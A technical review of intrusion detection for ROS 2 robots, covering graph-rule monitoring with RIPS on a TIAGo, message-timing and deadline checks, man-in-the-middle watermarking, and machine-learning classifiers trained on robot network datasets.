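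Every rule that compares names depends on the names being genuine. On an unsecured robot, an attacker can call a node `velocity_smoother`. RIPS therefore requires authentication, encryption and access control in SROS2's "Enforce" mode. Even then, each certificate belongs to an enclave, so an attacker inside an enclave that covers several nodes may be able to use any of their names.

The message functions have a similar limit. A rule can check `publishers` when a message arrives, but the paper describes this as checking which nodes publish on the topic, not which node sent the message. If a genuine node and a rogue node both publish on a topic, the rule can detect the extra publisher but probably can't tell which node sent a particular message.

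### Three attacks on a TIAGo

Soriano-Salvador and colleagues tested RIPS on the TIAGo while it ran the receptionist task, with ten runs per setting.

In the first experiment, an unauthorised node subscribed to the front camera. The count rule fired, and the `COMPROMISED` mode switched the camera off. The node received about 24 frames (0.80 seconds of video at 30 frames a second) when the monitor polled the graph every 0.5 seconds, and about 6 frames (0.19 seconds) when it polled every 0.1 seconds.

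In the second experiment, `recorder`, a legitimate node that normally records the camera feed, turned malicious and used Nav2's navigation action to send the robot towards a restricted zone. RIPS does not monitor actions directly, but a node that requests navigation through this action also subscribes to its feedback topic. `recorder` had no reason to subscribe, so the rule used that subscription to detect the attack. With polling every 0.1 seconds, RIPS responded in 0.832 seconds on average, and the robot did not reach the zone. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the TIAGo could travel 1.25 m in that time, plus its braking distance. The published standard deviation of 0.155 seconds implies that the slowest of the ten runs took less than 1.3 seconds, in which the robot could travel just under 2 m before braking.

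In the third experiment, `recorder` published a text message that contained a known piece of Linux attack code. A YARA pattern matched the code, and RIPS halted the robot. The response took 0.154 seconds on average at the shorter polling interval when the monitor read only the topic that carried the message. It was much slower when the monitor read every topic except two point clouds, because of the load from so many subscriptions.

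| Attack | Topics whose messages the monitor read | Polling interval | Mean response | Median response | Mean frames received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera subscriber | None needed | 0.5 s | Not reported | Not reported | 24.11 |
| Camera subscriber | None needed | 0.1 s | Not reported | Not reported | 5.66 |
| Navigation request | None needed | 0.1 s | 0.832 s | 0.820 s | 24.88 |
| Known payload | One | 0.1 s | 0.154 s | 0.155 s | 5.00 |
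| Known payload | One | 0.5 s | 0.326 s | 0.324 s | 10.22 |
| Known payload | All but two | 0.1 s | 3.799 s (doubtful) | 1.094 s | 31.66 |
| Known payload | All but two | 0.5 s | 1.945 s | 1.193 s | 37.88 |

These results give a fair idea of how quickly RIPS responds to an attack the administrator has anticipated. They provide little evidence about other attacks, because the researchers wrote each rule for the attack it would face. The navigation rule names only `recorder`, so a hijacked speech node could send the same goal without triggering it. A list of permitted subscribers would cover both. The YARA pattern is a fixed string of 23 bytes, and an attacker could probably avoid it by rewriting the code slightly.

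The paper also reports no false alarm rate. Measuring one would require running the same rules during many hours of normal work, including restarts and maintenance. A rule that stops the robot whenever a fifth program opens the camera could score perfectly in these experiments and still be unusable because it interrupts normal work too often.

### Why polling costs more than half an interval

If an attack begins at a random moment, the monitor next reads the graph half a polling interval later, on average. Polling every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.5 should therefore reduce detection time by about 0.2 seconds, but in the camera experiment it reduced it by about 0.6 seconds.

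The design of the monitor offers a likely explanation. The timer that reads the graph also handles the engine's replies. The monitor finds the new subscriber at one tick of the timer, the engine decides on a new alert level almost at once, and the monitor acts on the decision at the next tick. For a polling interval $T$ and a fixed processing time $c$, the mean delay is then

$$\frac{T}{2} + T + c = 1.5\,T + c.$$

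Without $c$, this gives 0.75 and 0.15 seconds for the two settings, close to the 0.80 and 0.19 seconds of video that the rogue node received. This calculation, which is not in the paper, assumes that both jobs run once per interval and that the engine replies within one interval.

The payload results fit the same explanation. A message reaches the monitor without waiting for a tick, so the only delay left is the wait for the engine's reply, which averages half an interval. The shorter interval should save 0.2 seconds, and it saved 0.17 with one topic. If the monitor acted on each reply immediately, the average response to the camera intrusion at the default setting might fall from 0.80 to about 0.30 seconds without any extra polling.

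At the same polling interval, the navigation attack took 0.83 seconds to stop and the camera attack took 0.19. The paper does not explain the difference. Timing in the navigation experiment may have started when `recorder` made its request, before the new subscription appeared in the graph, whereas the frame count in the camera experiment could only begin once the subscription was working.

Rule evaluation takes little time. In a separate benchmark on recorded messages, the engine spent about 95% of its time encoding, sending and decoding the events that pass between the two programs. RIPS can translate a rule file into a compiled program, which halved the evaluation time but reduced the total by only 3%. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues plan to merge the two programs to remove the communication overhead.

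### Errors in the payload figures

For the payload attack with nearly all topics monitored and polling every 0.1 seconds, the paper gives a mean of 3.799 seconds and a standard deviation of 23.078 seconds. Ten response times cannot produce this pair, because none of them can be negative. For a given mean $m$, the standard deviation of $n$ non-negative values is largest when all but one are zero. The remaining value is then $nm$, and the sample standard deviation is

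$$s_{max} = m\sqrt{n} = 3.799 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 12.0 \text{ seconds}.$$

At least one of the two figures must be wrong.

The mean of 3.799 seconds also conflicts with the paper's statement that the robot would travel less than 3 metres before halting in the worst case. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot would cover 5.7 m in that time. The statement fits the mean of 1.945 seconds for the longer polling interval, which gives 2.9 m, but the worst case for that interval was longer. The standard deviation was 2.176 seconds, so at least one run must have lasted about 4 seconds, enough to travel 6 m at top speed.

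The frame counts suggest that a typical response was much faster than 3.799 seconds. The malicious node received 31.66 frames on average, or 1.06 seconds of video, which is close to the median response of 1.094 seconds. However, 31.66 can be the average of nine whole numbers but not of ten, and the same is true of every other frame average in the paper except 5.00, which fits either number. The frame statistics therefore appear to leave out one run per setting, possibly a slow one.

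The medians are the safest figures to use because one extreme or mistyped value barely affects them. Monitoring nearly all topics made the median response about seven times slower at the shorter polling interval and almost four times slower at the longer one.

### Keeping the rules current

*SROS2* describes most ROS 2 graphs as largely static while they run, but lists exceptions. Robots in a fleet join and leave the network for missions or maintenance, and some programs add a sequence number to a node's name to keep it unique. A wildcard such as `camera_*` covers the changing names, but it also lets an attacker use any name that matches.

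Start-up changes the graph as well. Nodes appear one at a time, and a node may appear before its publishers do. In *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS 2 Robot Architectures*, Damera and Baras (2026) generate nodes that create their publishers only when a manager program configures them, and remove the publishers on clean-up or after an error. A rule that requires exactly one publisher would raise an alarm whenever the publisher is missing for one of these reasons.

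A restart can trigger a false intrusion alert under a rule that allows only one publisher. A crashed node stays in the graph until its lease runs out. If it restarts before then, the graph may briefly contain both the old and the new publisher under the same name.

Maintenance tools also cause false alarms. Yu and colleagues note that the standard ROS 2 command-line and recording tools join the system as subscribing nodes. A technician who checks the camera's frame rate on the TIAGo would add a fifth subscriber and trigger the alarm. The monitor is also a node, so the limits have to include it. One RIPS example allows five nodes, including RIPS.

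RIPS can handle some of these changes. In the same example file, too many nodes raise the level to `ALERT`, which is soft. When the number returns to normal, another rule lowers the level and adds one to a counter, so a single restart has only a mild, temporary effect. A third rule raises the level to `COMPROMISED` once the counter exceeds five. But the counter never resets, so a robot that runs for weeks could reach `COMPROMISED` through ordinary restarts.

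An administrator could also add a grace period, but a graph rule cannot wait three seconds and check again, because RIPS evaluates graph rules only when an event arrives. Instead, one graph rule could store the time of the first suspicious change, and another could clear it when the graph returns to normal. An external rule, which the engine evaluates periodically, could then raise the alarm if the stored time is more than three seconds old. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues did not test such a rule. A grace period would suit an unexpected subscriber to a log topic better than an unexpected publisher of velocity commands, since the TIAGo can travel 4.5 m in three seconds.

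### Newer tools for checking the graph

Martín and colleagues published a journal version of the design behind RIPS in 2025. The prototype seems to have no direct successor yet, but two other tools address parts of the same problem.

Damera and Baras reduce the upkeep by generating the reference from a design model. An engineer describes the robot's nodes, topics and connections in SysML v2, a standard language for modelling systems. Their software then generates the skeleton of the ROS 2 code and a monitor that compares the running graph with the model every five seconds. After changing the model, the engineer reruns the generator to update both the code and the monitor.

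They also give a bound on the detection delay. Suppose that the monitor samples the graph at gaps of at most $h$, that the observed graph is accurate once the real one has been stable for a time $\delta$, and that the monitor publishes its report within $\eta$ of a sample. It then reports a lasting departure within

$$\delta + h + \eta$$

of its start. With $h$ at five seconds, this is far too slow to stop a false velocity command, but it may be fast enough to find a node that listens to the camera for hours.

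Damera and Baras tested the monitor on a generated robot with 11 nodes, without a simulator. They changed the laser scanner's driver in three ways: it published on a different topic, sent the wrong message type or used different delivery settings. The monitor reported each change in its first cycle and named the node and the topic. None of these changes was an attack, and the check has a security gap. The monitor reports any node missing from the model, but it checks only the publishers and subscribers that the model contains. When the driver moved its data to `/scan_raw`, the monitor reported that the expected publisher was missing from `/scan`, but not that a new one had appeared. A hijacked camera node that kept its normal topics and also began to publish on `cmd_vel` would probably go unreported.

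The second tool, `rosgraph_monitor`, is a maintained ROS 2 package whose latest version dates from 2 November 2026, according to its ROS Index entry. The ROS class documentation shows that it waits to be notified of graph changes instead of polling at fixed intervals, which could avoid much of the delay in RIPS. It also tracks publishers and subscribers by their identifiers, so it can distinguish two publishers even if their nodes have the same name.

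The package's built-in checks report nodes that have disappeared, topics with a publisher but no subscriber or the reverse, and topics with the wrong message rate. They do not report unexpected new nodes, but the package publishes the whole graph as a message, which a short program could compare with a list of permitted names. Since October 2026 the package has also tracked changes to node parameters, which could help detect an attacker who raises a speed limit through a service call.

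## Detecting attacks from message timing

Robot control software works in fixed cycles, so many topics have a steady rate. The Nav2 controller sends a velocity command every 50 milliseconds while the robot drives, and a camera may send a frame every 33 milliseconds. A monitor can detect extra, late or missing messages on these topics without reading their content, so it needs little computation and can often work on encrypted traffic. Timing can also reveal a rogue node that gets past a graph rule by using a permitted name, because its extra messages raise the rate.

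### Interval, jitter, age and callback duration

The **interval** is the time between consecutive messages on a topic. If message $i$ arrives at time $t_i$, the interval before it is $\Delta_i = t_i - t_{i-1}$.

**Jitter** is variation in timing, but researchers measure it in different ways. *Optimizing ROS 2 Communication for Wireless Robotic Systems* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard deviation of the delay from sender to receiver. For a monitor that records only arrivals, the standard deviation of the intervals between arrivals is easier to calculate.

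**Message age** is the time from publication to receipt. The ROS 2 documentation's *TopicStatistic* page defines it as the difference in system time between DDS publishing a message and the ROS layer taking it. If the publishing and receiving nodes run on different computers, any difference between their clocks distorts the measured age.

**Callback duration** is the time a node takes to run the function that handles a message. Response time also includes the wait before the function starts. In a node that runs one callback at a time, a flood of messages on one topic can therefore lengthen the response time for messages on other topics.

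ROS 2 can measure the intervals between messages and the age of each message for any C++ subscription, but the feature is off by default. When enabled, it publishes the mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and sample count every second, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *About topic statistics* page. In sample output from the documentation's *Enabling topic statistics (C++)* tutorial, a program that published every 500 ms had a mean interval of 499.3 ms and a standard deviation of 0.45 ms, which shows how regular an undisturbed topic can be. But the same output lists 619 interval samples for a ten-second window, when that publishing rate would produce only about 20 messages, so an administrator should test the count before using it in a rule.

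NVIDIA's *Greenwave Monitor*, a maintained ROS 2 package, subscribes to topics and compares their message rates with expected values. It is a debugging tool, but an intrusion detector could also use its results.

### Testing a 20 Hz command topic

A simple detector learns its limits from recordings of normal operation. It raises an alarm if an interval is too short or too long, or if the number of messages $N_W$ in a window of length $W$ is too low or too high:

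$$\Delta_i < \Delta_{min}, \quad \Delta_i > \Delta_{max}, \quad N_W < N_{min} \quad \text{or} \quad N_W > N_{max}.$$

The limits need some slack. A 20 Hz topic produces 72,000 intervals an hour, so limits that cover 99.9% of normal intervals would still cause 72 false alarms an hour.

Suppose that normal intervals on `cmd_vel` range from 35 to 65 ms and that a one-second window normally contains 19 to 21 commands. An attacker adds a second publisher that also sends 20 commands a second, which doubles the count to 40. If both publishers keep perfect time, each false command also splits a 50 ms interval into two parts, at least one of which is no longer than 25 ms. The interval test then raises an alarm within 15 ms of the first false command, while the count test has to wait for the end of the window.

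| Situation | Commands in one second | Intervals | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 20 | About 50 ms | None |
| Second publisher at 20 Hz | 40 | Alternately short and long, such as 20 and 30 ms | Both tests |
| One false command | 21 | One normal interval split in two | Interval test |
| Publisher stops | 0 | None, because nothing arrives | Count test |
| Attacker replaces the publisher and sends at 20 Hz | 20 | About 50 ms, perhaps after one irregular gap | Usually none |

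The last row shows the main weakness of timing tests. The same problem occurs in cars, whose control units exchange periodic messages over a shared cable called the CAN bus. *ATHENA* (2025) calls attacks that keep the normal period "timing opaque" and notes that they evade frequency-based detection.

### How long the window should be

Real networks deliver commands less evenly. Suppose that each command now takes between 0 and 100 ms to arrive. Two genuine commands can arrive together, so a short interval no longer indicates an attack, and the detector has to rely on counts. With a sending period $T$ and a delay that varies by up to $J$, the highest count that genuine traffic can produce is

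$$N_{max} = \left\lceil \frac{W + J}{T} \right\rceil.$$

The table applies this formula to the 20 Hz topic. The last column assumes that the detector checks the count only at the end of each window, that the attack starts at a random moment, and that delivery is steady at the time.

| Window | Usual count | Highest genuine count | Count with a second 20 Hz publisher | Count with 2 false commands a second | Mean delay in detecting the second publisher |
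|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 or 5 | 0.2 s |
| 0.5 s | 10 | 12 | 20 | 11 | 0.35 s |
| 1 s | 20 | 22 | 40 | 22 | 0.6 s |
| 5 s | 100 | 102 | 200 | 110 | 2.6 s |

Uneven delivery can add two commands to a window of any length, which is 50% of the usual count in a 0.2-second window but only 2% in a five-second one. A short window therefore needs a high limit on the command count to avoid false alarms, and an attacker who sends only two false commands a second stays below that limit. The five-second window detects this slow injection, but a robot moving at 1 m/s travels an average of 2.6 metres before the detector reports even a fast one.

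A detector can run a short and a long window at the same time, since counting takes almost no computation. *KD-GAT* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in cars, where detectors that examine one message at a time are fast but miss relationships between successive messages.

### Harmless causes of irregular timing

Wi-Fi can disturb timing as much as an attack. Lee and colleagues sent messages between two laptops 30 times a second over 5 GHz Wi-Fi, with ROS 2 set to deliver every message. On a clean link, jitter was 2.5 ms for 32 KB messages and 57.6 ms for 256 KB messages. When the researchers dropped 1% of packets, the 32 KB messages arrived at a rate of only 1.33 a second.

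Retransmission causes much of this irregularity. By default, the sender checks for lost messages every three seconds, so missing messages can arrive late and in a burst. After a ten-second break in a stream of 231 KB messages, a sender with storage for 400 unacknowledged messages tried to deliver all the stored messages at once. The rate fell as low as 5 Hz and stayed low for a long time. With storage for only ten messages, the rate quickly returned to 30 Hz.

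Velocity commands are much smaller and rarely need splitting into packets, but they share the link with the large streams, so reducing jitter before tuning the detector is worthwhile. Lee and colleagues made each DDS message fit into one packet, checked for losses at twice the publishing rate and limited the storage. On the clean link, these changes cut jitter for 256 KB messages from 57.6 to 2.4 ms.

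Recordings of normal traffic should come from the network the robot will use. *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) used a cable for its 270 test scenarios because delays vary more over Wi-Fi. Timing limits learned on a cabled test bench would probably be too tight for a warehouse robot on Wi-Fi.

Processor load has a similar effect, because a busy computer may run the publisher or the monitor late. Callback durations also rise when the operating system pauses a callback to run another program. Abaza and colleagues calculated a callback's execution time, excluding these pauses, from its start and end times and the kernel's record of switches between programs. If the duration rises but the execution time doesn't, the likely cause is competition for the processor, although an attacker can create that too.

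Some topics have no regular rate. A node may publish a new goal, a map change or an emergency stop only when that event occurs, so these topics need a different kind of check. Messages on `cmd_vel` can also stop between driving tasks, so a detector should apply the lower rate limit to that topic only while the robot has a goal.

Network delay can bunch messages together, but it can't create new ones. If a topic carries 40 commands a second for a whole minute and its publisher sends only 20, there is almost certainly another source. That source may still be harmless, such as a technician's joystick. Missing or late messages are much weaker evidence of an attack than extra ones, because ordinary faults often cause them.

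### What a missed deadline reports

DDS can detect missing messages through its deadline setting, which specifies the longest expected time between messages on a topic. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Quality of Service settings* page, a publisher that exceeds its deadline can trigger an "offered deadline missed" event in its own program, and a subscriber that waits too long can trigger a "requested deadline missed" event in its own. The deadline is unset by default, so neither event occurs unless it is set.

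A carelessly set deadline can stop a robot's components from communicating. DDS connects a publisher and a subscriber only if the publisher's deadline is no longer than the subscriber's, and it treats an unset deadline as infinite. If an administrator sets a 150 ms deadline on the wheel controller, which subscribes to velocity commands, but none on the velocity smoother that publishes them, the wheel controller receives no commands.

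The ROS package `rosgraph_monitor` instead treats the publisher's deadline as the expected interval between messages and compares it with the measured rate, so a 20 Hz publisher has to declare a deadline of 50 ms. That deadline is too strict for an alarm, since half the intervals may be slightly longer. The administrator can avoid the conflict by setting the deadline to 50 ms on the publisher and 150 ms on the monitor's own subscription.

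A missed-deadline event contains little information. The ROS 2 documentation's *Struct rmw_requested_deadline_missed_status_s* page lists a running total of missed deadlines and the increase since the program last read the status. The total rises by one for each deadline period without data, so with a 150 ms deadline, 1.5 seconds without data adds about ten. A crashed publisher, a weak Wi-Fi signal and a deliberate flood can all produce the same number.

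Comparing missed-deadline reports from the publisher and the subscriber can narrow down the cause. If only the subscriber reports missed deadlines, the messages were probably lost or delayed on the way. If the publisher reports them too, it stopped sending on time. But a crashed publisher reports nothing, so a crash can look like lost messages. Neither pattern shows whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

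The event also doesn't cover every delay. According to the design document *ROS QoS* (Burek, 2019), ROS 2 checks the deadline when a message reaches the middleware interface, so a message that arrives on time and then waits too long for its callback doesn't count as a missed deadline. ROS 2 may also merge several events into one notification, and the original design leaves out services and actions.

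Deadlines cannot detect extra messages, because a second publisher only shortens the gaps between messages. If the genuine publisher stops, a false one on the same topic can hide the failure by continuing to send messages on time. A separate "matched" event can help by notifying a subscriber whenever a compatible publisher connects or disconnects.

### Man-in-the-middle attacks

An attacker who intercepts and forwards messages adds no publisher and can leave the number of messages unchanged. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Cross-Layer Attacks on ROS 2*, Ryu, Lee and Park found that network delay rose when such an attack began, while the ROS 2 nodes continued as if communication were normal.

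Intervals can miss this delay. If a node sends messages at times $s_i$ and the attacker delays each one by the same amount $d$, then

$$\Delta_i = (s_i + d) - (s_{i-1} + d) = s_i - s_{i-1}.$$

If an attacker delays every message by a constant time $d$, only the first interval between arrivals after the attack begins is longer. Message age, the time from a message's timestamp to its arrival, rises by $d$ and stays high. Age is therefore the better measure if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree and the attacker can't alter the timestamps.

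Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, tested a man-in-the-middle attack on a TurtleBot3 that received 50 velocity commands a second over Wi-Fi. Network jitter stayed almost the same while the attacker changed the commands, but it rose from below 1 ms to between 3 and 10 ms under two kinds of flooding. The researchers appear to have measured jitter with a separate test stream, so the result is weaker evidence about the intervals between commands.

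They then added a timing watermark, a deliberate pattern in the gaps between commands. The controller changed each interval by a random amount from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 ms. The receiver calculated the kurtosis of the last 250 intervals, which cover five seconds:

$$K = \frac{m_4}{m_2^2}.$$

The receiver computes $m_2$ by averaging the squared differences between each interval and the mean interval, and $m_4$ by averaging the fourth powers of those differences.

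Kurtosis ($K$) measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. The attacker's software added irregular delays that changed the distribution, and the detector raised an alarm if $K$ fell below 2.0 or rose above 4.5. It detected all 20 attacks and raised one false alarm in 20 legitimate runs.

This is encouraging, but 20 runs are too few to establish a useful false alarm rate. If one in 20 five-second windows caused a false alarm in continuous use, the robot would have one every 100 seconds on average. At 50 Hz the normal interval is 20 ms, so with the published settings about 16% of the random changes would make it negative, which is impossible. The controller must have altered those values, but the paper doesn't explain how. The watermark also makes the command stream irregular, which could affect control and rules out a tight interval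 test on the same topic.

### Phase space analysis

Means, counts and kurtosis all ignore the order of the intervals. For example, the repeating patterns 45, 55, 45, 55 ms and 45, 45, 55, 55 ms have the same mean and spread, but a plot of each interval against the previous one separates them. The first pattern gives only the points (45, 55) and (55, 45), while the second also gives (45, 45) and (55, 55).

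Phase space analysis extends this idea. For a series of measurements $x_t$, it builds points from the current value and several earlier ones:

$$\mathbf{y}_t = (x_t,\ x_{t-\tau},\ x_{t-2\tau},\ \ldots,\ x_{t-(m-1)\tau}).$$

Here $\tau$ is the gap between the chosen values and $m is how many there are. Takens' embedding theorem shows that, under certain conditions, enough delayed values of one measurement reproduce the structure of the whole system that generated it. A detector builds the shape from normal traffic and then checks how far new traffic departs from it. It can do this by dividing the space into cells and comparing how often the points fall in each.

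*Nonlinear Phase Space Analysis for Anomaly Detection in ROS 2 Communications* (Locklier, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of South Alabama, used the method to detect man-in-the-middle attacks. The testbed connected several simulated robots to physical computers. The detector used only features specific to ROS 2, with no data from the operating system or the network, so it could suit a monitor that only has access to ROS.

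The thesis's abstract reports that the method identified the attacks in both the main experiment and a validation test, but gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. Without those figures, there is no basis for preferring it to a simple test of message age. Locklier analysed the recordings afterwards, so the result doesn't show how quickly the method would detect attacks on a moving robot. Random Wi-Fi delays could be a particular difficulty, because the theorem assumes that a system's next state follows from its present one.

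### Watching callbacks instead of messages

An attack can also change timing inside the receiving node. If a second publisher doubles the rate on `cmd_vel`, the wheel controller's callback may run twice as often. If a flood overloads the computer, callbacks take longer to respond.

Kang, Kim and Kwon (2025), in *Watch Your Callback*, used ros2_tracing to record callbacks on a simulated TurtleBot3 while it built a map. They measured how long each callback took to respond and how often it ran. To create test cases, they injected controlled faults and modified the recorded data, simulating both malicious and harmless anomalies. They compared three models:

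- An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly at random. Unusual observations need fewer splits to separate from the rest.
- A one-class support vector machine (OCSVM) draws a boundary around normal data and flags anything outside it.
- An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each observation and reconstructs it. After training on normal data, it tends to reconstruct unusual observations badly.

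The table gives the best reported results. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is high only when both are high.

| Model | Best F1 score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.94 | 1.3% |
| OCSVM | 0.98 | About 1.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.99 | 1.0% |

These scores suggest that attacks change callback timing clearly enough to be detected, at least in simulation. On a physical robot, Wi-Fi problems, changing processor load and sensor delays could each raise the false positive rate. Even a 1% rate may be too high if each alarm stops the robot automatically, because an autoencoder making one decision a second would raise about 36 false alarms in an hour of normal driving.

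The detector also works offline, on traces saved during a run, as in the ROS 2 documentation's tutorial *How to use ros2_tracing to trace and analyze an application*. This is useful for investigating an incident or checking a day's recordings overnight, but it can't stop a false command before it reaches the motors. A live version would have to read the trace as it grows, update the measurements continuously and run the model fast enough for the robot to respond. The F1 scores don't measure speed, so anyone adapting the method would need to measure its attack latency on the robot's own computer.

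## Training a classifier on network traffic

Timing tests compare one or two measurements with limits that an administrator can set by hand. A trained classifier combines dozens of measurements, such as packet sizes, rates and gaps, and learns from recordings how attack traffic differs from normal traffic. It usually works from packet headers, so it needs no list of permitted nodes and may keep working when the robot encrypts its messages. Published accuracy is often above 99%, but many of the tests were much easier than detecting an attack on a working robot.

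### From packets to alarms

Most studies follow the same steps:

1. A logging computer captures the packets on the robot's network, typically with the Linux tool tcpdump. To obtain examples of attacks, the researchers attack the robot during some recordings and note the times.
2. Software groups the packets into time windows or flows. A flow contains the packets that travel between the same two addresses and ports with the same protocol.
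3. The software summarises each window or flow as a row of numbers called features, for example packets per second, mean packet size and longest gap.
4. A learning algorithm fits a model to these rows.
5. The model gives each new row a score $s$, and the detector raises an alarm if $s$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. A simple way to choose $\theta$ is to score some normal traffic held back from training and pick a value that only 1 in 1,000 rows exceeds.

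The grouping affects which attacks the model can detect. Suppose a robot's network carries 2,000 packets a second, mostly camera data, and an attacker injects 20 velocity commands a second. The total rises by 1%, which normal variation could easily hide. If the software groups packets into flows, the attacker's connection gets its own row. This works best in ROS 1, where each publisher normally has a separate TCP connection to each subscriber. In ROS 2, several topics from one process can share the same ports, so one flow may mix commands with camera frames. ROS connections can also stay open for as long as the robot runs, so the software has to split them into shorter pieces to produce rows in time for an alarm.

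### What each kind of training needs

A supervised model learns from traffic labelled as normal or attack, while an unsupervised model looks for unusual traffic without labels. Researchers often also call training on normal traffic alone unsupervised, although someone has to check that the recording contains no attacks.

| Training data | What someone has to supply | Attacks the model tends to miss | Typical false alarm |
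|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled normal and attack traffic | Realistic attacks with correct labels | Kinds of attack absent from the training data | Harmless traffic that resembles a training attack |
| Normal traffic only | A recording free of attacks | Attacks that resemble normal traffic | A new map, program or network |
| Unlabelled mixture | A recording in which attacks are rare | Attacks that are common in the recording | Rare but harmless events |

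Labeling the training data can make a large difference to accuracy. Da Silva, Santoso and Zheng flooded a ROS 2 topic in simulation and trained four neural networks to detect the attack. The best supervised network reached 97% accuracy and the only unsupervised one reached 64%, according to a summary in *Securing Swarms* (Boone and Afghah, 2025). An accuracy of 64% is poor for an attack that a simple message count should detect. The experiment also doesn't show how well the best supervised network would detect anything other than flooding.

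### A support vector machine for injected data

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two labelled classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Antunes, Dalmazo and Drews used an SVM to detect injected data in ROS 1 in *Detecção de Ataques de Injeção de Dados no Tráfego de Rede* (September 2022). They simulated a TurtleBot3 that built a map while exchanging messages with its control program over a network. An attacker injected false data for one to two minutes at a time. They trained the SVM on one 24-hour dataset and tested it on another, computing seven features for each 30-second window. Three were rates (bits, packets and TCP packets per second), three described packet size, and the last was network utilisation.

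The SVM classified 92.5% of the test windows correctly. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 89.2%, because attacks took up only 10.8% of the windows. The counts in the paper give a clearer picture:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 202 | 110 |
| **Normal** | 105 | 2,463 |

The SVM caught 65% of the attack windows and wrongly flagged 4.1% of the normal ones, or about one false alarm every 14 minutes over the day. The paper's conclusion lists a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 65%, but these figures are swapped, since sensitivity is the share of attacks caught.

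These results are modest, but the separate test dataset makes them more credible than many later ones. Thirty-second windows would be too slow to protect a moving robot, even if the classifier made no mistakes.

### Robot data as images

A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies small filters across an image to find local patterns. In *Trusted Operations of a Military Ground Robot* (2023), Santoso and Finn trained a CNN to detect a man-in-the-middle attack on the GVR-BOT, a US Army research robot running ROS 1. They used the attack tool RosPenTo to replace the operator's velocity commands with data from another node, and the robot stopped responding to the operator.

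The CNN's input consisted of decoded messages rather than packets, although the paper calls it network traffic. A second computer subscribed to the robot's topics and recorded 33 values ten times a second, including battery voltage, motor temperature, commanded speed and actual speed. The researchers scaled these values and arranged successive samples as the pixels of an image. They also added a voting filter, which accepted a decision only after the CNN had produced it three times in a row.

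| Method | Samples per image | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1 | 91.2% | 15.5% |
| CNN | 1 | 98.2% | 3.6% |
| CNN with voting | 1 | 99.2% | 1.6% |
| CNN with voting | 5 | 100% | 0% |

All four versions flagged every attack observation. The perfect score in the last row requires three separate images of five samples, which take 1.5 seconds to collect. At its top speed of 2 m/s, the robot could travel 3 metres in that time. With one sample per image, the same vote takes 0.3 seconds.

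The design of the recordings makes the accuracy hard to interpret. The published recording lasted ten minutes, and the attack began after about five and continued to the end. Battery charge, motor temperature and wheel encoder counts can drift during a run, so the CNN may have partly learned to tell early samples from late ones. The data also contained a real sign of the attack, since the robot no longer moved as commanded. A recording that starts with the attack and ends with normal driving would help show how much the CNN relied on each.

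### ROSIDS23 and its near-perfect scores

*ROSIDS23* (Değirmenci, Kırca and colleagues, 2023) provides labelled traffic from a physical ROS 1 laboratory for researchers who have no robot on which to test attacks. A switch copied all packets between a robotic arm, its controller and the ROS master to a logging computer. The team recorded four hours of normal operation and four one-hour sessions, each with nine minutes of one kind of attack. They then used CICFlowMeter to convert the packets into flows with 83 features.

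| Class | Flows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62,511 | 45.7% |
| Denial of service | 31,000 | 22.7% |
| Subscriber flood | 30,064 | 22.0% |
| Unauthorised publishing | 7,817 | 5.7% |
| Unauthorised subscribing | 5,289 | 3.9% |

In a subscriber flood, the attacker repeatedly subscribes to a topic under fake identities until the master and the publisher run out of resources. Attacks took up 36 of the 480 recorded minutes but produced 54% of the flows, and the two flooding attacks produced 82% of the attack flows. A model's overall accuracy on this dataset therefore depends heavily on how well it detects floods, which are the easiest attacks to recognise.

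*Detecting Robotic Cyber Attacks in Robot Operating System Networks* (Karamollaoğlu, 2025) compared 15 models on ROSIDS23. The best was gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence so that each corrects errors of the earlier ones. It reached 99.8% accuracy and wrongly flagged 11 of 12,503 normal flows. It missed 2.55% of the unauthorised subscriptions, the hardest class. Training took 17 minutes, but classifying the whole test set took 0.63 seconds, so speed should not prevent its use on a robot.

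A single decision tree reached 99.0%, so the classes in this dataset are very easy to separate. The attacks may be conspicuous, or the data may contain clues to the class that would not occur on another robot. *ROSIDS23* lists the source and destination addresses and the time among its features, and Karamollaoğlu does not mention removing them.

### From a water tank to a ROS 2 system

Boone and Afghah tried to avoid labelling robot data by transferring knowledge from a different system. Their labelled source, WUSTL-2021, contains 53 hours of traffic from an industrial testbed that monitors the water in a storage tank. About 7% of its 1.2 million samples are attacks. The target was *ROSPaCe* (Puccetti, Nardi and colleagues, 2024), a ROS 2 dataset with 30 million samples that combine network, operating system and ROS measurements. They did not use the target's labels in training.

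The two datasets have different features, 23 in the source and 60 in the target, so one model cannot read both directly. The method deals with this as follows:

1. Each dataset has its own encoder, a neural network that converts a sequence of 25 samples into 512 numbers. These numbers place the sequence at a point in a space that both datasets share.
2. Training pulls similar sequences together and pushes different ones apart. For each sequence $x$, the method picks a similar sequence $p$ and a different one $n$, and minimises

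$$L = \max\{d(x,p) - d(x,n) + m,\ 0\},$$

   where $d$ is the distance between two points and $m$ is a required margin. In the source, $p$ has the same label as $x$ and $n$ the opposite one. In the target, $p$ is close to $x$ in time and $n$ is further away.
3. A classifier learns to separate the source's attacks from its normal traffic, which shapes the shared space around that distinction.
4. A second network, the domain discriminator, tries to identify which dataset each point came from. The encoders train against it, so they learn to make the two datasets indistinguishable.
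5. A further term rewards compact, well-separated clusters. It is the largest spread within a cluster divided by the smallest distance between clusters, and training makes it smaller.
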